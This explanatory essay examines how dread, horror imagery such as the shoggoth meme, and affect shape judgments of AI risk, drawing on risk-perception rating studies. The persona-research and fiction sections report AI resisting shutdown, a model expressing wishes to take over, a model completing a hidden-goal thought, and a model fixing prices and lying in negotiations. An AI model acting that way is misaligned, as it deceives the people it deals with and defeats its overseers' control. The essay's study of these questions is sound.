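# Dread, Horror Imagery and Emotion in Judgments of AI Risk

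## What dread, horror and affect mean in judgments of risk

People judge dangers partly by how those dangers feel. Psychologists began studying this in the 1970s and 1980s, when policymakers worried about public anxiety over new technologies, especially nuclear power. The same questions now come up about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers think could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who discuss that possibility often borrow the language and images of horror fiction. Dread and frightening presentation might affect how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, which policies they support, and how accurate experts' forecasts are.

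A single claim, written twice, shows the problem. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, has a one-sentence definition of "loss of control" over AI, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes. Lightly reworded as a warning, it reads:

> One or more general-purpose AI systems may come to operate outside anyone's control, and getting control back may be very costly or impossible.

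Here is an invented horror version:

> It learned to smile by watching us. It was still smiling when the engineers threw the switch and nothing happened. By morning it was looking out of every screen in the city, and no one could ever close its eyes again.

Suppose a reader sees only one of these. How should the reader's probability estimate, level of concern, and policy preferences depend on which one they see?

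The story offers no evidence about probability. It describes just one of many ways people could lose control of an AI system, so it cannot be more likely than the dry sentence, which covers them all. A reader who finds it more likely has made a mistake in logic, whatever the real odds are. The story can reasonably raise a reader's probability of loss of control in general only if it contains an argument the reader had not considered, such as that a system could hide its aims until the switch no longer worked. The smile adds no evidence for that argument.

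Concern is harder to judge because it can reasonably depend on how bad an outcome would be, and the dry sentence gives almost no detail about that. A reader who is unmoved by it may have failed to picture what it means. Support for a policy should depend on probability and severity, but also on what the policy would cost and whether it would work, which neither version addresses.

### Risk as probability and severity

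Toxicologists and epidemiologists usually treat a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its effects, as Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths are then equal risks, because each comes to 100 expected deaths. The expected total doesn't show whether a person is reacting to the probability or to the size of the effects.

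In judging AI risk, it is useful to separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough, and that loss of control could be as bad as human extinction, though opinions on its probability vary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because of its severity. Two people can therefore be equally alarmed while disagreeing about how likely loss of control is.

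They may also have different events in mind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read plainly, that could include a failure that engineers fix within a day, which the 2026 definition would exclude. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no common, clear definition. Even the worst loss of control may not kill everyone, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for outcomes in which humanity survives but is permanently marginalized. A reader who infers extinction from "loss of control" is therefore making a further assumption, whether or not they picture a monster.

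### Affect, fear, anxiety, dread and horror

Affect is a fainter feeling than dread or horror. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe it as a "faint whisper of emotion", a quick sense that something is good or bad, which the person may not notice. Their examples are the feelings evoked by the words "treasure" and "hate". In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) propose that people's mental images of things are tagged with good or bad feelings, and that people consult these tags when making judgments because doing so is easier than weighing pros and cons. This shortcut is called the affect heuristic.

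Affect has only a direction and a strength, while an emotion also has an object, usually involves the body, and often brings an urge to do something. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* notes that fear and disgust are both unpleasant and both make people want to get away, but differ in how they feel and in what people then do. It also treats "the creeps" as a distinct emotion within the disgust family. A survey that measures only how bad AI makes people feel can't distinguish between people who are frightened, disgusted or have the creeps.

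In their 2001 article *Risk as feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues class fear, anxiety and dread as anticipatory emotions, which a person feels now in the face of a risk. They contrast these with anticipated emotions, such as the regret a person expects to feel later if things go wrong. They also argue that anticipatory emotions often diverge from a person's considered view of a risk, and that when this happens the emotion often drives behaviour. Someone could assign the same probability to an AI catastrophe before and after reading the horror version and still act quite differently.

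Loewenstein and colleagues list the three emotions without telling them apart, but ordinary usage does so fairly well:

- Fear has a definite object, close at hand, and brings an urge to escape it.
- Anxiety is vaguer. The anxious person expects something bad and may not be able to name it.
- Dread is about something definite that lies ahead and that the person sees no good way to avoid. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may dread it for a week.

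A person can be anxious about AI with no particular outcome in mind. A person who dreads an AI takeover has one.

Horror is more contested, and some theorists doubt that it is a separate emotion. A workable definition is fear mixed with revulsion or shock at something that violates familiar categories. In *Awe or horror*, Taylor and Uchida argue that horror is a response to harm so extreme that it breaks a person's picture of how the world works. One of their examples is a parent who starves a child as a punishment, which contradicts what a parent is supposed to be. In their first study, they analysed answers from 188 Americans who had recalled an occasion of either awe or horror. The horror group reported less certainty and more obstacles than the awe group, and expected to need more effort. The horror group had been told in the instructions that horror involves harm or damage, so the study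 is not evidence for the link with harm. The difference in certainty is better evidence, since both groups read the same words about something they could not fully understand at the time.

One of Taylor and Uchida's distinctions fits AI awkwardly because, in their account, horrified people see the harm as already happening or past, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast. A forecast can arouse dread directly, but horror seems to need a real or invented scene, such as the one in the story about the smile.

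### The feeling of dread and the dimension called "dread risk"

"Dread" also has a technical sense, which readers of this literature often confuse with the feeling. In the psychometric paradigm, researchers have people rate many hazards on many qualities and then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. A well-known 1978 study, which Clahsen and colleagues describe, covered 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. One scale ran from "common" to "dread", and another measured the severity of consequences. The dimension that researchers call dread risk combines several such ratings. Hazards score high on it when they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and frightening. A person could rate AI near the top of this dimension after calmly reading a technical report, while feeling very little.

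Researchers disagree about how much the dread dimension reflects feeling. Slovic and colleagues interpreted the early rating studies as evidence that feelings of dread were the main influence on how the public saw and accepted risks. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tested this by giving some people emotional wordings of the dread scales and others neutral ones. The project had 1,838 respondents from 28 countries. The emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change ratings of severity, which had much more influence on how people judged a hazard's consequences. Griffiths concluded that dread risk is mainly an unemotional measure of how bad the consequences would be.

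That conclusion may go too far. Questionnaire wording is a mild way to arouse emotion, and something stronger might have changed the severity ratings too. But the result does mean that we can't conclude people are frightened of AI just because they rate it high on dread risk, though this inference is common.

### Framing: content, tone and images

Framing is the choice of how to present something. In the strict sense, two frames carry the same information in different forms. Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe a study in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Among those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one.

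Follow-up studies suggested that this happened because the percentage brought to mind a fairly harmless picture of one person who would probably hurt nobody, while the count brought to mind violent patients, in one case "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". The judgments came from trained clinicians working in their own field, and the message contained no picture or alarming adjective.

People also use "framing" more loosely, for stressing some facts and leaving out others. Then the two audiences have learned different things, and it may be perfectly reasonable for them to respond differently. So it helps to separate what a message can vary, using the dry sentence about loss of control:

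- Content is what the message claims, including any evidence and any probabilities. Adding "and most people would die" changes the content.
- Tone is the manner of the wording. Starting the sentence with "Terrifyingly" changes the tone and hardly anything else.
- Images are the pictures beside the words, or the scenes that the words themselves describe. Printing the unchanged sentence next to a metal skull with red eyes changes the images.

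The horror version changes all of these at once by adding claims (the system deceives people, and it spreads overnight), dropping the neutral tone and giving the system a face. This is horror-coded framing, which presents a risk through monsters, doom, gore, uncanny pictures or similar conventions. If its readers gave higher probabilities than readers of the dry sentence, nobody could tell which change was responsible. A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time, but this is difficult because even the skull hints that the machine has a body and means to kill.

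### p(doom), calibration and the forecast nobody can score

People discussing AI often express their view of the danger as a single number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a mostly online group with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and it spread widely in 2023. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the probability below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.9% or higher.

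Estimates of p(doom) vary partly because people are answering different questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave about 50% in 2023 to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to extinction as a result of building it. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom). Other people give a number that applies only if someone builds superintelligent AI, and readers then compare it with unconditional estimates.

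A standard check on ordinary forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of ten events, about two should occur. But ten is a small sample. Even if the events are independent and 20% is exactly right for each, there is about a one in nine chance that none will occur.

Calibration also leaves something out, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. The Brier score captures both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. For ten forecasts of 20%, of which two come true:

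(2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 8 × (0.2 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (1.28 + 0.32) ÷ 10 = 0.16

A lower score is better. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25, and a forecaster who gave 100% to the two events that happened and 0% to the other eight would earn a perfect 0. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so anyone who inflates a number to alarm people can expect a worse score.

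None of this works for extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% to human extinction by 2100 and another gives 50%. If people are still around in 2101, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.25. If they are not, nobody works out a score. Every score that anyone computes will therefore favour the lower number, and a forecast of 0% will look best, however great the danger was. Survival would also be only weak evidence for the lower forecast, because the 5% forecast made survival 95% likely and the 50% forecast made it 50% likely, a ratio of just 1.9. And there is only one case, so nobody can count how often 5% forecasts of extinction come true. A permanent loss of human power might leave someone alive to score the forecasts, but it would still be a single case, perhaps decades away. Researchers can score the same people on nearer and more ordinary questions, though a good record there may not carry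 over.

If fear has pushed someone's p(doom) too high, or a lack of fear has kept it too low, the outcome will not reveal the error in time to be useful. Researchers have to rely largely on comparing people who saw the same danger presented in more or less frightening ways. They can then measure how a frightening presentation affects probability estimates, concern and support for policy.

A gap between two groups' estimates does not show whether the effect is an error. If readers of a frightening version put the chance of loss of control at 30%, and readers of a plain version with the same content put it at 10%, something other than the evidence has moved at least one group. The frightening version may have misled its readers, or readers of the plain version may have pictured nothing and so taken the claim too lightly. Similarly, a person's dread of AI could be fitting even if it came from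 a film, in the sense that AI really is dangerous in the way the person feels it to be.

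## Horror imagery in talk about AI

Writers imagined dangerous artificial beings long before anyone could build a thinking machine. AI researchers inherited those stories, and in 2022 people in their circles added another monster.

### From Frankenstein to Skynet

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein builds a creature out of dead bodies, recoils from it and abandons it. The creature, lonely and rejected, kills people close to Frankenstein. It also asks him for a mate. He starts making one but tears it apart, partly because the pair might have children who would threaten the existence of the human species.

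The fear of human extinction is fairly recent. According to *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), nearly everyone in the West thought humanity was indestructible until Christianity began to retreat in the nineteenth century. Byron imagined a world without people in his poem *Darkness* (1816), and Mary Shelley took up the theme in *The Last Man* (1826).

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company's factory makes artificial workers called robots, from the Czech word for forced labour, who revolt and kill every human but one. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it does so when its operators try to shut it down.

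These stories are not evidence about real AI, and Čapek was writing before electronic computers existed. But HAL and Skynet both illustrate an idea that AI safety researchers defend on other grounds, which is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The idea's appearance in famous films doesn't make it more or less likely to be true.

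### The shoggoth

On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a crude drawing of two tentacled creatures covered in eyes, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. One was labeled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The other wore a small smiling mask and was labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly.

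Shoggoths are creatures from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, which he wrote in 1931. An ancient alien species makes them as slaves. They are huge masses of jelly that change shape and grow eyes to suit their work, and they eventually destroy their makers' civilization. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* points out that shoggoths can speak only by imitating their dead masters, a detail that suits language models especially well.

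People had already connected shoggoths with AI in 2015, when Google released DeepDream, a tool that turned ordinary photographs into tangles of animals with too many eyes. After seeing one of these images, a Reddit user asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci, traces the history from there. The Reddit user was describing a picture that a model had produced, while Tetraspace's later drawing uses the shoggoth to represent the model itself.

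The shoggoth image spread quickly in early 2023. One artist drew a more elaborate version with its parts labelled as the stages of training. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used that version to explain the stages in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. Elon Musk posted a shoggoth image that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. The AI researcher Lambert shows in *What's With the Shoggoths?* that fans made mugs and soft toys, and that there were still shoggoth stickers at a party during a big AI conference in December 2025. The historian Burton (2024) suggests in *The Octopus Is Back* that the image caught on because the octopus evokes both an otherworldly intelligence and the ability to reach everywhere.

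Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts and 630 images from ten years of X (formerly Twitter). They found that people used the shoggoth partly to show that they belonged to the AI community and partly to teach outsiders how language models work. A shoggoth on someone's laptop may therefore signal membership rather than fear. The collection is good evidence of how people pictured AI, but it doesn't show whether seeing the pictures made anyone think a catastrophe was more likely. Because Goujon and Ricci searched for the word "shoggoth", their collection also can't be used to estimate how common horror imagery is in talk about AI generally.

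A presentation can also be frightening without a monster. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" means superintelligent AI. The title gets its force from flat certainty and the word "everyone", without any creature or gore. The American edition was subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and the British edition *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The American subtitle is more frightening, although the argument is the same. Sales figures would not isolate the subtitle's effect, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

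### Two accounts of horror

In *The Philosophy of Horror* (1990), the philosopher Noël Carroll argued that the monsters of horror fiction are both threatening and impure, meaning that they mix or violate the categories people use to sort the world. A zombie is both dead and alive, a werewolf is both man and animal, and a blob has no proper shape. A hungry tiger is threatening but belongs to one category, so it arouses fear without revulsion.

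Carroll also held that the mere thought of a monster can horrify a reader who does not believe it exists. Someone could find the shoggoth horrifying while assigning zero probability to an AI catastrophe.

Taylor and Uchida, by contrast, write about real events that contradict people's schemas, which are their general beliefs about what things are like. People normally make new information fit their schemas. When the first plane hit the World Trade Center in 2001, people took it for an accident, which matched what they knew about air crashes. After the second plane hit, they could no longer believe that and had to revise their schemas.

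The second study, with 134 Americans, compared awe and horror with contentment. In awe and horror, but not in contentment, people experienced something that clashed with their existing schemas and felt a need to revise them. This need was stronger in horror than in awe.

The shoggoth easily meets Carroll's test. It is impure because it is a shapeless animal that stands for a machine and wears a human expression, and it is threatening to anyone who knows from Lovecraft's story that shoggoths kill. It fits Taylor and Uchida's account less well. A program that could hold a conversation may well have broken people's schema of a computer in 2022, but chatbots are ordinary now. People also already have a schema for monsters, so they can easily absorb a drawing of one. On this account, a shoggoth soft toy should horrify hardly anyone, even though it is still impure in Carroll's sense.

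Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, is a useful comparison. Nobody can see or smell it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to it. Radon is threatening but not impure, because it behaves as other gases do. It doesn't break a schema either, since a homeowner can think of it as another dangerous gas, like carbon monoxide, and install a fan. Both accounts imply that radon will horrify few people, which seems right, and that the horror a thing arouses is a poor guide to how many people it kills.

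Carroll's account and Taylor and Uchida's account differ on whether an undramatic AI catastrophe would be horrifying. In one such catastrophe, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide better, until people cannot take the decisions back. There is no monster, so Carroll's account gives no reason to expect horror. But someone who realised that humans no longer ran human institutions would lose a very basic assumption, and on Taylor and Uchida's account that could be horrifying, though too late to be a useful warning.

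### The shoggoth as an argument

The drawing also makes a technical argument, and the labelled version from 2023 sets it out most clearly. Its parts match three stages of training:

- The monster's body is pre-training, in which developers train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing.
- A small human face is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions.
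- A smiley on a stick is RLHF.

The claim is that the friendly assistant is a thin layer on top of something much larger that nobody understands.

Much of this is right. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), explains that a model has to learn to produce all sorts of characters to predict text by all sorts of people. Developers then train it to produce mainly one of them, a helpful character they call the Assistant. The drawing's proportions are out of date, because developers now do far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, but the basic order of events is still correct.

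A model can also stop behaving like the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it away from that character. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a role to play and asked whether it was a large language model, it normally answered that it was both a language model and an engineer. After the alteration, it denied being a language model and talked about "the dance of efficiency". Ordinary training can have worse effects. Marks and colleagues cite work in which a model trained to write insecure computer code began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

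The monster adds two things that this evidence does not support, and one is malice. Tetraspace did not intend any, and in posts collected in *Shoggoths and Masks* described the creature as a powerful inhuman thing that "kills you out of indifference". Tetraspace meant the drawing to suggest an intelligence that works completely differently from a human one. Lovecraft's story is ambiguous about why the shoggoths revolt. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* reads the revolt as closer to a machine malfunctioning, while Lambert describes the shoggoths as developing minds of their own and rebelling. A viewer who knows neither the story nor Tetraspace's explanation may well assume that the monster means harm.

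The drawing also adds a hidden self. It shows a single creature that exists before the mask and holds it up, which suggests that the creature is pretending. In training, the developers add the mask. Tetraspace was replying to a post by a user who also called GPT-3 "a mirror", which is nearly the opposite of an alien, since a mirror shows only what people put in front of it.

Marks and colleagues compare two views. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the language model has its own aims and plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons. On the "operating system" view, the model is like a simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The engine has no aims and only predicts what the Assistant would do.

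Several findings favour the second view, at least for the models studied so far. In a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they could use to increase or reduce the harmful behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have brought out a kind of villain the model had already learned to imitate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models can recognise when they are generating their own text only after developers have trained them as assistants. It argues that to the extent a model has a self, it is the Assistant. If that is correct, the nearest thing to a self is in the mask, which is the reverse of what the drawing suggests.

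This does not rule out a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues admit that patterns carried over from human writing may be the easiest for researchers to find, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is. They leave open whether a model could have aims that belong to none of its characters, and whether this might change as training changes. In an exchange Lambert quotes on the same question, one person asks whether there is any real identity underneath or only a pile of masks, and another replies that masks do not compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. That is true, but whatever does the computing need not want anything.

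An assistant character can itself behave badly, so it would also be a mistake to relax just because there may be no monster behind it. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

Some AI outputs that seem to reveal a monster may come from horror stories about AI in the training text. Researchers gave an earlier Claude model the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the thought with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in the later training encouraged this goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, which was plentiful in the model's training text. They call HAL 9000 and the Terminator bad role models, and cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues,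 who found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is direct evidence that stories about AI can affect AI systems, but not evidence of how they affect human judgment.

### The stories experts say are missing

Some academics think that frightening stories also mislead the public. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature and education. The interviewees described hopeful stories, in which AI solves the world's problems or works like magic, and frightening ones, in which it either surpasses humanity and takes over or threatens people's jobs and safety. They all thought this polarisation was unhelpful, and they blamed most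 of it on the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies.

They felt that stories about everyday and practical uses were missing, such as gardening, caring for elderly people and tracking bird migration. One of them pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in a drone's video feed and help with hospital scans, so a story about "good AI" or "bad AI" leaves out something important. Chubb and colleagues also mention the eerie music in films about AI, which they think reinforces the idea of an uprising or hidden manipulation. Such music changes the tone of a scene without adding any claim.

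The agreement among the interviewees is weaker evidence than it seems. The interviewers asked which stories were missing, which assumes that some are, and the interviewees were specialists with a professional interest in subtler stories. Chubb and colleagues say that they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Testing whether takeover plots dominate would require counting them among AI stories, and testing whether they mislead people would require comparing similar audiences who had and had not seen them. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had their own experience of AI to compare with the films.

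### The charge that doom talk is marketing

A more hostile criticism is that frightening talk about AI serves the companies that make it. Several writers argued this in September 2026, after AI researchers issued a new round of public warnings. Richard Seymour made the case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which Jacobin illustrated with a still from *Terminator 2*. Marx argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about escaping AI agents generate press and impress investors. Lennard complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that such stories distract from data centres and military uses.

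In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in *Fortune*, communication professor Serazio (2026) gives the fullest explanation of how the pitch might work. Serazio argues that companies that need enormous investment have to seem to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. People would also expect a technology that powerful to handle routine office work. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, but accepts that the risks may be real.

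Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of helping people start businesses. Companies apparently prefer to leave extinction out of their paid advertising. Extinction talk might still work on investors, but that is a separate claim, and testing it would take evidence about how investors respond to such warnings. It is not enough that companies have grown rich while issuing them.

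Ball makes a different complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), arguing that the industry has imposed the whole story by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a myth of geniuses whose creations are beyond the rest of us. Ball says interviewers then defer to people from AI companies instead of questioning them. Ball would rather challenge this framing than argue about numbers and probabilities.

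Ball is right about the deference, since someone good at building AI may have no special skill at forecasting its effects on the world. But challenging the framing can't replace arguing about probabilities. A warning may resemble the plot of *R.U.R.* and still be true, and a government deciding whether to restrict AI needs some idea of how likely the danger is.

The speaker's motive also can't show whether AI is dangerous, though it does affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to AI being extremely dangerous, and thinks company insiders would issue warnings 80% of the time if it were and 40% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warnings should then raise the reader's estimate to about 18%. If insiders would warn just as often either way, because warnings bring in money, the estimate should stay at 10%. So if the warnings are marketing, the reader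 has a reason to ignore them, but not a reason to think AI is safe.

The charge also fits some speakers better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work in the field, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell but no AI product, and they don't want anyone to build superintelligent AI.

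## Rating studies: where AI falls among dreaded and unknown risks

Ratings are better evidence than pictures for how dangerous people think AI is. The psychometric paradigm became famous partly because of nuclear power, which scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale in the early studies. People might see AI the same way or quite differently.

### How ratings become a map

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues set the pattern in 1978 with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, the study of 30 activities and technologies. Slovic later extended the work to a longer list of hazards and summarised it in *Perception of risk* (1987). The procedure is roughly this:

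1. Researchers choose a list of hazards. The 1978 list included bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power.
2. People rate every hazard on several seven-point scales, such as how voluntary, how new or how fatal it is.
3. Researchers average the answers, which leaves one number per hazard on each scale.
4. They check which scales rise and fall together across the hazards, and use factor analysis to replace each bundle of similar scales with a single factor.
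5. They plot the hazards on a map with the factors as its axes, and see whether a hazard's position goes with other judgments, such as how strictly people want the government to regulate it.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Here are some invented average ratings for four hazards:

| Hazard | Dreaded | Fatal | Uncontrollable | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Handguns | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
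| Food colouring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Bicycles | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first three columns are nearly the same. A correlation of 1 means two columns rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. "Dreaded" and "fatal" correlate at .92, and each correlates at .98 with "uncontrollable". "New" correlates at 0 with "uncontrollable" and at only .20 and −.20 with the other two.

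Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scales that captures as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In this table, the first component captures 73% of the variation. It correlates at .98 with "dreaded", .98 with "fatal" and 1.00 with "uncontrollable", but not at all with "new". The second component captures the other 27% and is equivalent to the "new" column. Two numbers can therefore replace the four scales, and plotting them puts the hazards at the corners of a square, with nuclear power at the corner that is both dreaded and new.

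A person has to name the components that the computer finds. The first one includes dread, but "uncontrollable" would be a better name for it than "dread risk", because it matches the "uncontrollable" column exactly. This is another reason not to read a high score on dread risk as a report of fear.

Slovic's map has dread risk on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Nuclear reactor accidents are high on both, and bicycles are low on both. Microwave ovens are fairly high on unknown risk but not on dread risk, while nuclear war is high on dread risk but not on unknown risk. X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to radiation, but in the early studies people rated X-rays as much more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded.

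Slovic also found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Unknown risk mattered less. This is the main reason to expect dread to affect AI policy, but the finding is only a correlation. A hazard that can kill thousands of people who never agreed to the risk gives people good reason both to dread it and to regulate it, so the dread need not be what makes them want regulation.

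### A thousand risks

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Its Basel Risk Norms cover 1,004 words and short phrases, including "vaccination", "nuclear energy" and "artificial intelligence". In one group, 2,360 people each rated 20 risks on nine seven-point scales like those used in 1978. Another 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 risks were, on a scale from −100 to 100.

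The first component of the nine scales looked much like dread risk. It correlated at .82 with perceived risk, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in how risky people thought the 1,004 things were. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so the correlation can't come from people trying to keep their own answers consistent.

The second component did not match the unknown-risk factor in Slovic's map. The scales for how new a risk is and whether the people exposed know about it were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second. The second component also explained barely more of the variation in ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. The Basel ratings therefore have one large dimension and several small ones, instead of Slovic's two.

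This may have happened because components depend on the list of hazards as well as on the people rating them. Suppose we remove handguns and food colouring from the toy table. The remaining new hazard is dreaded and the remaining old one isn't, so "dreaded" and "new" now correlate perfectly and the second dimension disappears, even though nobody has changed their ratings. Likewise, whether AI is "high on unknown risk" partly depends on what else was on the list.

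On the Basel dread scale, raters judge whether a risk is one that "individuals can reason about calmly" or one for which they have great dread. This wording refers to people in general, so a rater who feels calm about AI could still give it a 7 because other people seem frightened.

Hussain and colleagues also tested how much the nine scales leave out. Together, the scales explained 81.8% of the variance in perceived risk, and adding data on which words people associate with each risk raised this to 91.0%. Some of what the scales left out was how common or familiar a word is, and some was its emotional tone, such as how sad or frightening people find it. So emotion seems to be related to perceived risk in ways that the standard scales, including the dread scale, don't capture.

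The ratings are also old by the standards of AI. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people who rated "artificial intelligence" were probably not thinking of a chatbot they used in daily life.

### Generative AI beside phishing and malware

A more recent study puts a current form of AI on the map, although only next to other digital hazards. For Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 300 Italian workers rated seven hazards in April 2025. About half of the workers had jobs in information technology. They rated overall risk from 1 to 7, then answered five questions about dread risk and four about unknown risk, also on seven-point scales. The averages were:

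| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored almost a full point higher on unknown risk than any other hazard. Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of answers, and every group rated generative AI the most unknown hazard. Even the group that rated its own cybersecurity expertise highest gave it 4.07, compared with 2.03 for theft of login details.

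Generative AI ranks in the middle of the list on dread risk, slightly above phishing, but people rated it as much less risky than phishing. Dread and perceived risk usually rise together. Their averages correlate at about .91 across the other six hazards, but adding generative AI lowers this to about .75. These correlations are rough with so few hazards, but they suggest that a middling dread score can go with a low risk rating when people aren't sure what the harm would be.

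The questionnaire also defined generative AI as technology that creates content such as images, text and videos, and gave ChatGPT as an example. The workers were therefore not rating a machine takeover, and someone who thought that superintelligent AI would kill everyone could still have given generative AI a low rating.

### Hazards are not people

Slovic's map shows correlations across hazards. It can't show whether people who dread a hazard more than others do also think it riskier, because the averaging in the third step removes all the differences between people.

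Suppose Anna and Ben each rate two hazards. Anna rates nuclear power 7 for dread and 6 for risk, while Ben rates it 6 for dread and 7 for risk. Anna rates bicycles 2 for dread and 1 for risk, while Ben rates them 1 and 2. The averages are 6.5 on both scales for nuclear power and 1.5 on both for bicycles, so average dread and average risk correlate perfectly across the two hazards, even though the person who reports more dread of each hazard rates its risk lower.

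In the Italian study, workers who gave generative AI a higher dread score tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of .47), but dread accounted for only about 22% of the differences in their risk ratings. Their scores for unknown risk were unrelated to how risky they thought it was (a correlation of −.05).

Neither kind of correlation shows that dread makes people see more risk. Perceived risk could instead cause dread, or the two could be partly the same thing. Someone who has just rated a hazard as fatal, catastrophic and uncontrollable has already more or less said that it is risky, so a high rating on the "risk" scale would be expected. Testing whether a feeling changes a judgment requires an experiment in which researchers change the feeling.

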